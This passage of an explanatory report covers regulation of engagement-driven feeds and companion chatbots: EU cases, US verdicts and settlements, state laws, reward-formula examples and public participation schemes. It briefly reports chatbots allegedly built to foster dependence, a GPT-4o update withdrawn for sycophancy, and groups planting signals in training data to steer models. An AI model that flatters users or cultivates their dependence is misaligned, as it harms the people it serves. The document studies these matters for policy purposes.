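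By the end of November 2026 the Commission had announced no final decision and no binding commitments in any of these three design cases. The matters it had settled concerned other duties. In December 2025 it accepted TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency and fined X €120 million over its paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and its obstruction of researchers. On 30 November 2026 it made commitments from Meta binding, as The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports. Users will be able to reach the tool for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of between 11 and 20. Anyone can check that promise by counting clicks, but it is much harder to check whether a recommender has become less engagement-driven. That may be one reason the design cases are taking longer.

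### American juries and the design argument

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 34, so people who believe a feed has harmed them generally have to sue. Platforms have two strong defences against these suits. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields them from liability for what their users post, and the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers many of their choices about which posts to show.

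Claimants therefore sue over the design of the product. Infinite scroll, autoplay and late-night notifications work the same way whatever the videos contain. According to Fortune (2026), the states that sued Meta alleged that it built such features to exploit adolescents' vulnerabilities and maximise engagement. They also brought consumer-protection claims, alleging that Meta had played down harms documented in its own research. It is harder for a company to blame users' posts when the claim is that the company itself misled people about its product.

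The argument that a platform's design causes harm is easiest to make about notifications and hardest to make about ranking, because ranking means choosing among users' posts. A platform can reply that nobody would scroll all night through dull content, so any harm must come from the content. A claimant can answer that the company chose viewing time as the reward, and that this choice determined which content each person saw. Platformer, a technology newsletter whose writer first expected the states' case to fail, says judges and juries have begun to accept that design falls outside both defences.

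| 2026 | Case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | New Mexico against Meta | Jury orders $375 million |
| 25 March | One young woman against Meta and Google | Los Angeles jury awards $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against Google |
| May | Kentucky school district against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap | Combined settlement of $27 million before trial |
| August | New Mexico against Meta, second stage | Judge orders a further $567 million and design changes |
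| 26 August | 47 states and others against Meta | Settlement of up to $17.1 billion |
| Autumn | Alabama against TikTok | Settlement of $100 million to $300 million |

The two March verdicts rested on different grounds. QOSHE's *Two verdicts in two days* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles jury found the companies negligent in designing their platforms, while the New Mexico jury found violations of consumer-protection law. New Mexico's case also covered child exploitation, so the sum in that case wasn't for addictive design alone. TikTok had settled with the Los Angeles claimant in January on undisclosed terms, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group. DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement* reports that Meta is appealing the Los Angeles verdict and challenging the New Mexico judgments.

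The $6 million award is trivial for Meta and Google and didn't require either of them to change a feed, but it matters because thousands of private lawsuits on similar grounds were still pending after Meta's August settlement, according to Fortune (2026). If 5,000 claimants each won the same amount, the total would be $30 billion, although many cases will be weaker than this one and an appeal could reduce or cancel the award. The next federal trial for a school district, in a case brought by Tucson, was due in January 2027 as of May (Tech Oversight Project, 2026).

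New Mexico also used public nuisance law, which lets a judge order a company to remove a condition that harms the public. The state asked for age verification, an independent monitor and changes to the algorithm, according to Gettysburg Connection's *Two verdicts in two days*. The judge's order requires the company to pay money and change Facebook and Instagram, so a nuisance case can change a product's future design, which awarding damages to one person can't do.

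### What Meta's settlement changes

The states' trial against Meta began in Oakland on 18 August and ended eight days later in a settlement. Meta admitted no wrongdoing but will pay $12 billion over ten years, plus about $5 billion if its competitors accept similar terms. A separate deal with Texas adds $1 billion. The judge approved the agreement as fair, according to National Law Review's *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement*.

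Users under 18 get a combined limit of two hours a day on the two apps, and only a parent can lift it. Meta will block access between midnight and 6 a.m., mute most notifications during school hours, interrupt continuous scrolling every 15 minutes, and hide like counts by default. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes a Stanford researcher's complaint that the deal doesn't address infinite scroll.

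The settlement also leaves the default ranking unchanged. Teenagers can choose a chronological feed, but Mondaq's *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement* notes that the engagement-optimised feed stays on unless they do. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* adds that Meta only has to remind them of the choice four times a year. A teenager who uses Instagram for 90 minutes a day is still 30 minutes short of the limit, so the ranker is still rewarded for keeping them on longer.

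The settlement directly addresses competition between apps. If Instagram alone shuts teenagers out after two hours, some will open TikTok, and the limit will reduce Meta's advertising more than it reduces their screen time. The extra payment therefore depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting equivalent limits and paying comparable sums. If they do, Meta's own limits on daily use and night access would become stricter. The condition can lapse if a similar new app attracts at least 5 million teenagers for 30 minutes a day over four consecutive months. California's attorney general said the states wouldn't be satisfied until they had dealt with the entire industry, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026).

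About a month later TikTok settled with Alabama. Digital Trends' *TikTok agrees to daily usage limits for teens* (2026) lists limits much like Meta's and one further measure, a non-personalised feed as the default for teenagers. The default matters because, according to a Commission figure cited by Slovenske novice, only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose the feed without profiling that EU law requires it to offer. But a non-personalised feed can still maximise engagement, for example by showing every teenager the videos with the longest average viewing time.

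The litigation also revealed some of Meta's internal figures. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, fewer than 2% of users had adopted some of the safety tools, and under 1% of young American users had enrolled in parental supervision. Even if a tool halved the harm to its users, 2% adoption would reduce total harm by only about 1%, assuming those users were typical. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company designed its software to encourage engagement even where this damaged users' mental health. His testimony supports the states' account of Meta's objective, but it is less direct evidence than a launch metric or a set of weights would be.

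More might have become public if the trial had run through October as planned. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, points out that Mark Zuckerberg never faced cross-examination there. An independent auditor will now have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, but the public will see only non-confidential summaries.

### State laws on feeds for minors

California and New York have tried to regulate teenagers' feeds by law. California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, passed in 2024, prohibits platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" unless a parent consents. Broadly, an addictive feed selects or orders other people's posts using information about the user or their device, with exceptions such as for accounts the user has chosen to follow. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, from the same year, takes a similar approach. It takes effect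 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules, and she published a draft in September 2025.

Both laws restrict the information a ranker may use about a minor but not what the ranker may maximise, so the feed of generally popular videos described above could comply.

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the California law. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to block the feed rule. The court found that NetChoice hadn't shown the rule was unconstitutional for platforms in general, and thought that whether a ranker expresses a platform's own message depends on how that ranker works. A single company could still challenge the rule based on its own feed. The court did block a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default, concluding that this was not the "least restrictive way" to protect minors'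 mental health (quoted in Kosseff, 2026, *The First Amendment Problems With Meta’s $17 Billion Deal*).

### Lawsuits and laws on companion chatbots

Section 230 is a weaker defence for chatbot companies, because it covers content provided by others and a chatbot's replies come from the company's own model. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the app's design had made him dependent on it. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, including claims that treated the app as a defective product, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury examined how Character.AI had trained or tested its models.

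In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that the company designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence, and OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. He died before OpenAI released the April 2025 update that it later withdrew for sycophancy, so the company's admissions about that update don't settle the claim. His parents would need evidence about how OpenAI trained and selected the earlier version.

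Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. An earlier draft of the California bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards and other techniques for increasing engagement, but legislators dropped that provision. A company could therefore follow both laws and still choose its chatbot model based on how many users return the next day. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, New Mexico's order against Meta also extends some protections to AI chatbots.

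### Whether an authority can choose a better reward

The Commission's November finding comes closest to editing a reward, and an invented example shows how hard that would be. Suppose a ranker scores each video as

score = predicted seconds watched − k × predicted chance that the user presses "not interested"

In a hypothetical example, TikTok predicts that a user will watch a video about extreme dieting for 40 seconds and has a 30% chance of marking it "not interested". For a cooking video, the predictions are 25 seconds and 2%. Each video's score is the predicted watch time in seconds minus k times the chance of "not interested", so with k at 20, the dieting video scores 34 and the cooking video 24.6. If the Commission orders TikTok to give explicit preferences more weight and TikTok doubles k to 40, the scores become 28 and 24.2. TikTok has complied, but the dieting video still ranks first.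 The cooking video ranks first only when k is above about 54, and the value needed would differ for other videos and users.

An order to remove viewing time from the formula is clearer, but the ranker would still have to maximise something. If TikTok used replays and shares instead, a user who replays dieting videos might get much the same feed. TikTok could also remove viewing time from the ranker but keep releasing whichever version raised it in A/B tests, so the order would have to cover the metric used to choose releases too.

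Instead of writing formulas, an authority can set limits that apply whatever the ranker maximises, such as the two-hour limit and the night block. Regulators, like the employers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis, may need such restrictions because they can't measure what they care about. A limit is easy to check and doesn't require understanding the model, but it treats a teenager learning the guitar from videos the same as one who can't stop watching them.

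The Commission could instead specify a result, for instance that no more than 2 in any 20 videos shown to a minor concern dieting or self-harm, and let TikTok decide how to achieve it. Isola's standard is based on results, since she thinks a safeguard's effectiveness depends on whether it reduces how often, and for how long, users get sequences that are harmful through repetition. Béjar likewise wants "effectiveness obligations", with somebody other than Meta measuring the harm young people experience.

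Regulating results is the most promising approach, because it leaves engineers free to find a good method and gives them a reason to look for one. But the authority has to choose a measure, which will also be a proxy. TikTok could meet the 2-in-20 limit by classifying fewer videos as dieting videos. An auditor would have to draw its own sample, label it independently and change its method from time to time. Meta's settlement allows for part of this, since the auditor will set or approve the metrics and Meta must correct any material weakness the auditor finds. The auditor's other recommendations aren't binding.

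### Free speech, competence and delay

Kosseff, a legal scholar, objects to Meta's settlement on free-speech grounds. He calls it "jawboning", in which officials press a company into restrictions that the Constitution bars them from imposing directly. The settlement requires Meta to reduce teenagers' exposure to content about topics such as eating disorders, which could also keep useful advice from them. It also requires Meta to hide like counts, which the Ninth Circuit had blocked California from requiring. Checking ages means collecting information about adults too, which threatens anonymous speech. Meta agreed to these terms, but it had warned that the case could cost it up to $1.4 trillion, and Kosseff argues that the company can't give up its users' rights.

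His points about content and anonymity are strong, but they apply less well to a rule about the reward. A ban on ranking by viewing time wouldn't single out any topic, and if it covered all users, platforms wouldn't need to know anyone's age. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices when it applies its own content standards to a feed, but explicitly left open the case of a feed that responds only to how users behave. A company that defends its ranker by saying it shows people what they watch may therefore weaken its claim to be expressing a view. The simplest engagement rewards would then be the easiest to regulate, and a ranker that also demoted hostile posts would have a better claim to protection.

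The Commission's rabbit-hole case would be harder to bring in an American court. The Commission objects to the repetition of particular themes, so a remedy would have to treat videos about sadness differently from videos about football.

Companies also question whether officials understand these systems well enough to redesign them, as TikTok did in part of its November reply. But the Commission's investigation of TikTok's design drew on internal data and documents, as well as interviews with specialists in behavioural addiction. Knowing how a ranker works also doesn't make a company an expert on its harms, as TikTok's use of removal figures suggests.

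There is better evidence that well-meant remedies can fail. Celebrity sleep reminders on a Chinese video platform, for example, increased night-time use. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says the optional chronological feed in the EU has produced no measurable improvement in young people's satisfaction or well-being. Given this uncertainty, an authority could order a trial before a permanent change. TikTok could remove viewing time from the ranker for a random group of adults for six months, then report their sleep, mood, satisfaction and app use. The Commission has already asked for regular testing of the algorithm, and requiring TikTok to measure sleep, mood and satisfaction would make those tests more informative.

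Delay is the hardest objection to answer. In EUobserver's *TikTok and Meta breaching the DSA, EU Commission finds*, from October 2025, a campaigner at European Digital Rights complained that the case against X had begun in 2023 and still had no final decision. X was fined two months later, for breaching duties much simpler to check than the effects of a ranker. The first finding on TikTok's design took almost two years, and Isola told Stokel-Walker that appeals in earlier cases had taken a year or more. The American states began investigating Meta in 2021, sued in 2023 and settled in 2026, by which time a user who was 13 at the start was 18 and too old for the settlement's protections.

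Investigations can change a company's behaviour before they finish. TikTok did not explicitly mention excessive use in its 2023 risk report. In 2024, after the Commission had opened its case, the company added a category for online well-being and listed a default screen-time setting of 60 minutes a day for minors among its measures. The Commission later judged such tools ineffective.

Dittmer blames part of the delay on the Act's design, because companies write their own risk assessments and the Commission then has to prove them inadequate without clear standards. She wants binding design standards that companies must prove they meet. The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act may move in that direction by requiring effective controls for switching off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. The Commission would then not have to prove in each case that autoplay is risky. A standard for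 the ranker would take longer to write, because someone would first have to set limits, such as how many sad videos it may show in a row.

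## Giving users and the public a say in the objective

Users and the public can also influence how these systems behave by picking a different feed, answering surveys, voting on rules for a chatbot, or agreeing to change their behaviour together to influence a ranker. Some of these methods let people change the reward, while others change only the data to which a company applies the same formula. For example, someone who stops watching cookery videos will see fewer of them, but the app will still maximise viewing time.

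### Feeds without profiling

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a version of their recommenders that doesn't use profiling. According to *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), that roughly means a version that isn't personalised. Meta's *New Features and Additional Transparency Measures* (2023) announced that Europeans could view Reels, Stories and search results that its usual systems hadn't ranked.

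People found these options hard to keep switched on. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes a case that Bits of Freedom, a Dutch campaign group, brought against Meta in September 2025. Facebook and Instagram users who chose the non-profiled feed got the profiled one back when they reopened the app or moved to another section. On 2 October the District Court of Amsterdam ruled that making people choose repeatedly caused "choice fatigue" and infringed their autonomy. It ordered Meta to remember Dutch users' choices and make the option easy to find.

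Meta had argued that any order should lapse after that month's Dutch election and that the changes would take six to twelve months. If the court had accepted both arguments, Meta would never have had to make the changes. Meta made them in January 2026. An appeal court upheld the order in March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, and Meta then took procedural objections to the Dutch Supreme Court.

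The dispute has spread beyond the Netherlands. Ireland's media regulator announced in *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (Coimisiún na Meán, 2026) that it would examine whether manipulative design keeps people from choosing a non-profiled feed. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026) that the campaigners' complaint was by then more than a year old. In a complaint about YouTube, EDRi (2026) argues that users shouldn't have to search through numerous settings. Meta has objected to draft EU guidelines that would make platforms present the profiled and non-profiled options equally. An easier design is possible, since Sitra's *How to turn off recommendation algorithms on the main social media platforms* gives LinkedIn full marks for letting people switch either temporarily or permanently.

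Very few people use the option of a non-profiled feed. The European Commission's figure for TikTok was 0.2% of users, but it doesn't show whether people dislike these feeds or can't find them. According to Fabbri, the Commission invited bids in August 2025 for research that would include how often people switch.

The Amsterdam order could help answer this question. Meta could publish the share of Dutch users on the non-profiled feed before and after January 2026, alongside the share in Belgium, where the old design remained. About 4% of users kept the old interface until at least mid-March because of what Meta called technical problems. If they were a roughly random sample, they would make a useful control group.

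Even a well-designed switch gives users little influence over the reward, because a feed without profiling can still maximise engagement. Topic settings have the same limitation. In December 2025, Instagram introduced Your Algorithm, which shows people the topics their Reels feed favours and lets them edit the list (The National, 2026). A user could replace dieting with cookery and still get whichever cookery videos would keep them watching longest.

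### Feeds that users write and share

Bluesky, a microblogging platform, gives users much more control. Since 2023, anyone has been able to write a rule for selecting and ordering posts and publish it as a feed for others to use. Advocates call such independent services middleware because they sit between the platform and its users.

A feed's creator can reject engagement as a goal altogether. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes one feed that shows art only from people with few followers, and another in which users add a post by replying to it with a particular keyword.

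Zhou and colleagues interviewed 24 creators and two developers of feed-building tools, and collected data on 88,302 Bluesky feeds in January 2026. About 39,000 of the feeds had no likes. Among the rest, the median was 3 likes, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000. The feeds had about 1.3 million likes in total. Even if every like had come from a different person, that would be about 4% of the 33 million accounts the researchers scanned. Likes are an imperfect measure of use, because people can read a feed without liking it and Bluesky doesn't reveal who reads each feed.

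Nearly all the feed creators interviewed relied on keywords rather than anything like a reward function, and some admitted they didn't fully understand their own filters and avoided changing them. Building a personalised feed to rival a large platform's would take technical skill and detailed data on how people respond to posts, and Bluesky has better access to that data than creators do. Creators also work unpaid, and some pay for servers themselves.

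Feeds whose creators also posted in them had a median of about 12 interactions per post, compared with 1.6 for the others. This may be because an active creator builds a community, or because people keep posting in feeds that are already lively. Either way, these figures suggest that few people want to design a feed, and that being able to design one helps others mainly when someone maintains a good one.

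### Rewards built from surveys

A company can let users influence the reward without writing a ranking rule by asking for their opinions. YouTube has long used signals from viewer surveys, according to *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (2024). Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, explained the method on the company's blog in 2021. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent watching as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. A model trained on these answers predicts the ratings of viewers who weren't asked.

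Including users' ratings in the reward can change which clip a recommender system ranks first. In a hypothetical example, viewers watch clip A for 10 minutes on average and have a 30% chance of rating it four or five stars. They watch clip B for 6 minutes on average and have an 80% chance of rating it that highly. Ranking by watch time puts A first. If the reward is average minutes watched multiplied by the chance of a high rating, A scores 3 and B scores 4.8, so B ranks first.

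Surveys let people give a low rating to a video they watched to the end, while a viewing log can't record that they disliked it. But the company writes the question, sets the cut-off and decides how much weight the answers get relative to clicks and advertising revenue. Asking "Did you enjoy this?" could favour different videos from asking "Was this worth your time?" The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Milli and colleagues found on Twitter that ranking posts by what people say they want can remove their political opponents' posts while keeping most of the attacks on those opponents.

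A company can also keep survey answers out of the reward and use them to check it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) recommends that platforms exempt some users from design changes for at least 12 months, publish the aggregate results and have auditors check them. If the exempt users and everyone else answered a survey question that the ranker had never trained on, the comparison would be less vulnerable to reward hacking.

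### Ranking for approval across opposed groups

Averaging people's ratings favours whichever side rates more. Bridging-based ranking instead favours content that people from opposing groups both approve of. The largest working example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write short notes adding context to misleading posts and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are.

Wojcik and colleagues explained the method in *Birdwatch* (2022), named after an early version of the programme. The software predicts each rating as

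rating = μ + (rater's generosity) + (note's helpfulness) + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Here μ is a constant, and a rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for unhelpful. The software estimates each rater's viewpoint from patterns in the ratings, without data on which party they support, so two people who keep disagreeing about the same notes get viewpoint estimates with opposite signs. The last term accounts for approval that comes from shared views, and a note's helpfulness is the approval left over. X publishes notes whose helpfulness is high enough, and its published documentation gives 0.40 as the standard threshold.

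Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, and left-wing raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-wing raters +1. Ninety left-wing raters give note A a 1 and ten right-wing raters give it a 0. Note B gets an average of 0.7 from each side.

| | Average rating | Note's helpfulness | Note's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.90 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Note B | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0 |

Note A has the higher average, but only note B passes the threshold. The real software also penalises large values when it fits the model, and the penalty is heavier for helpfulness than for viewpoint. It therefore attributes approval to viewpoint where it can, so a note needs broad support to get a high helpfulness score.

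Wojcik and colleagues found that people on Twitter who saw the selected notes were less likely to reshare the posts. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues reported in 2025 that reposts fell by about 46% and likes by about 44% once a note appeared, although much of a post's spread happens before that. The requirement for agreement also keeps most notes hidden, over 90% of them according to a 2025 finding by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research organisation. On the most divisive subjects, an accurate note may stay hidden because one side won't approve it.

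The volunteers choose the notes, but X wrote the formula and could change the threshold at any time. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can rerun the calculation and would probably notice such a change. Community Notes also doesn't change the feed's own reward, so a post with a note can still rank highly because people reply to it.

Stray and colleagues tested bridging in the feed itself. On average, their five rankings narrowed the gap between participants' feelings about the two parties by about as much as that gap typically grows in two and a half years in the United States. Participants felt slightly warmer toward the other party and slightly cooler toward their own.

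Only two of the five rankings reduced polarisation by a statistically significant amount. One promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning while demoting insults and outrage, and it reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations. The other added news from a range of reliable sources and reduced it by 0.044. Promoting the constructive posts without demoting the hostile ones had no significant effect, although the researchers couldn't establish that the two versions differed in effect.

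The ranking most similar to Community Notes, called Diverse Approval, replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted average Republicans and average Democrats would both find valuable. It had no significant effect on polarisation and reduced the time people spent on X. Because the ranking used a model's predictions, this result is only weak evidence about ranking by real people's votes.

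Adding news and adding posts that challenged political stereotypes also made users' reported experiences significantly worse. The ranking that demoted outrage didn't, which makes it the more promising of the two that reduced polarisation. Researchers and expert judges chose all five rankings, so participants had no say in what replaced engagement as the goal.

### Asking the public to write the rules

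In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution for a chatbot. The experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, used Polis, a website where people propose short statements and vote on one another's. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Polis sorts participants into groups that vote alike and can score each statement by how well it does in all of them:

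score = product over the groups of (agree votes + 1) ÷ (all votes + 2)

Suppose two groups each cast 98 votes on each of two statements. The first statement gets 93 agree votes from one group and 39 from the other, so it scores 0.94 × 0.40 = 0.38. The second gets 64 from each and scores 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42. The second ranks higher, although it has fewer agree votes in total (128 to 132). Like Community Notes, this method rewards agreement between groups, and it leaves out statements that divide them. The final text omitted demands to prioritise marginalised communities and to put individual liberty before collective welfare.

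Anthropic's researchers merged similar statements and reworded them into 75 principles, about half of which overlapped in substance with the company's own constitution. They trained one small model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. In constitutional AI the principles guide the training of the reward model, so the public's principles helped determine the reward. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the public's model showed less bias on a standard test covering nine social categories.

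Both models were built for research. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The participants had no vote on which principles the company kept for its product.

In 2025, some months after the GPT-4o episode had led it to promise "democratic feedback", OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to rank several possible answers to the same sensitive questions and explain their choices. It then compared their rankings with those a model produced by applying the Model Spec to the same answers. The two largely agreed. Where they didn't, OpenAI's staff considered changing the Model Spec. They adopted some changes but did not adopt others, including changes on erotica for adults and political content tailored to particular people.

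OpenAI published its reasons for these decisions, which is better than leaving participants to guess. But a revised Model Spec changes a chatbot only as far as training enforces it, and OpenAI didn't let participants set the weights in the reward. The rankings also have to be combined, which raises the same difficulty as the Borda count. And people who rank answers alone can't hear why others disagree.

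Meta's community forums, run with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, address that last problem. The lab invites a sample of the public to read background material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and answer the same survey before and after. A forum on generative AI in October 2023 involved 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities accepted chatbots using past conversations to improve their answers, and behaving like humans, as long as users were told.

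Unlike clicks, the survey results show what people think after hearing the arguments. But Meta chose the subject and did not commit to following the results. Meta could ask a forum whether CharacterFlywheel should aim for longer conversations, or how large a drop in engagement the company should accept to make users less lonely. Asking about the objective would test a company's willingness to share control much more than asking about labels and consent.

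### Steering a system through its data

People who have no invitation to take part can still coordinate what they give the system to learn from. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), worked out how large a group needs to be. The members plant a signal, such as an unusual character in their résumés, and pair it with the result they want the system to learn. If the system fits its training data as well as possible, then

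success rate ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) ÷ α) × Δ × ξ

Here α is the group's share of the data, ξ is how often the signal appears in everyone else's data, and Δ, which is at most 1, measures how strongly that data favours a different result. Suppose a group supplies 1% of the data and Δ is 1. If the signal appears in 0.1% of other people's data, the group succeeds at least 90% of the time. If it appears in 1%, the group is guaranteed to succeed only 1% of the time. A small group therefore does best with a signal that hardly anyone else uses. In experiments with tens of thousands of freelancers' résumés, very small groups could steer a model that classified skills.

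Later work shows how easily collective action can fail. Karan (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, found that poor coordination could cut a group's success from 100% to just under 60%, and that doubling a group's size didn't make up for a fourfold increase in inconsistency. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found that a group that succeeded almost every time alone dropped to nearly 25% success when a second group was active. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, study how the groups' sizes and the alignment of their goals affect such results. Their follow-up, *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), gives estimates that a group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the others.

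Drivers for the American delivery company DoorDash used a simpler method in a campaign called #DeclineNow. They agreed to turn down orders below a minimum, typically $7, because DoorDash offered declined orders to other drivers for slightly more. The invented case of Ben shows how refusals can raise pay. The software offers him 10 because he accepts 90% of such offers. If he accepted fewer than 76%, offering 12 would be more profitable. The software would still be maximising margin, and if he began to accept low offers again, it would learn to go back to making them.

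Refusing orders is risky for a driver when others accept them. Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner modelled the campaign in *Decline Now* (2024) and found that it always raised drivers' average gain. But when drivers far outnumbered orders, those who took part didn't benefit and did worse than those who stayed out. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) links this free-riding to a much older problem in organising collective action. Sigg and colleagues suggest that drivers work in shifts to reduce the surplus of drivers.

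### When a protest raises engagement

Social media users sometimes boost posts that they think an algorithm is suppressing. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 platform users, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds. The researchers then modelled what happens when a large group does so together.

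Their recommender stores ratings in a table of users and items and keeps only the strongest patterns. The strength of a pattern is its singular value, a standard measure from linear algebra. Suppose 100 people rate a popular book 1 and nine others rate a niche book 1, with every other rating at zero. The two patterns have strengths of √100 = 10 and √9 = 3. If the recommender discards patterns with a strength of 4 or less, it loses the niche book's ratings and recommends the popular book to everybody.

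Suppose 20 fans of the popular book also give the niche book 0.8. The weaker pattern's strength rises to about 4.3, so the recommender keeps it and the nine niche readers get the book they want. The fans still get the popular book because they rated it higher. If only ten fans rate the niche book this way, the strength reaches about 3.8 and the recommendations don't change.

The protest also helps the platform. Fedorova and colleagues measure engagement as the sum of all ratings, which rises from 109 to 125 in this example. A company that sells advertising against that activity would have gained from a campaign against its own algorithm. The platform's gain is a poor reason to give up the tactic, since the nine readers are better off too, but it gives the company little financial reason to change the reward in response.

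The researchers also tested the idea on data from the book site Goodreads. They added a few niche titles to the records of 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books. A recommender trained on the altered records made much better recommendations for the targeted niche readers, with little loss of accuracy overall. The test is good evidence that the mechanism works but weaker evidence that users could carry it out, because few real campaigns could recruit 80% of mainstream readers.

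A boycott, unlike boosting, would reduce engagement. *Crowding Out The Noise* also mentions data strikes, in which people withhold or alter their data to put pressure on a company. These hurt the company only if enough people join, and a person who stops using an app gives up its benefits. The strikers would still have to bargain for a different reward.

### Changing the reward or only its inputs

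The table compares what participants control in each case and who can reverse the result.

| Method | What participants can change | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Feed without profiling | Which of the company's rankers they use | The company, within limits set by law |
| Feed published on Bluesky | The ranking rule, if they write it | The feed's creator, or Bluesky by restricting access |
| Survey-based reward | The answers that train part of the reward | The company |
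| Community Notes | The ratings | X, by changing the formula |
| Collective Constitutional AI | The principles behind a research model's reward | Anthropic, in choosing what to use in its products |
| OpenAI's survey | Proposals for the Model Spec | OpenAI |
| Meta's community forums | The advice Meta receives | Meta, by ignoring it |
| Coordinated boosting or refusal | The data | The company by retraining, or participants by giving up |

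Only people who build custom feeds on Bluesky can deploy their own objective without anyone's approval, and few people use those feeds. In Anthropic's experiment, the public's principles did shape a reward, but the company decided which of them would reach a product. Dutch Facebook users can choose their feed, a right backed by a court order and a penalty of up to €10 million. This is the only enforceable right of the three, but it gives people the least control over the reward because they can't say what the feed should maximise.

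A company could narrow this gap by making a commitment before it consults anyone. Meta could, for example, let a forum choose between two launch metrics it already considers acceptable, and agree to use the winner for a year. The law could also require a company to respond publicly to a forum's proposals, much as employers must consult workers' representatives about automated systems. Without such a commitment, participants can't tell in advance whether their input will help decide the outcome or only serve as market research.
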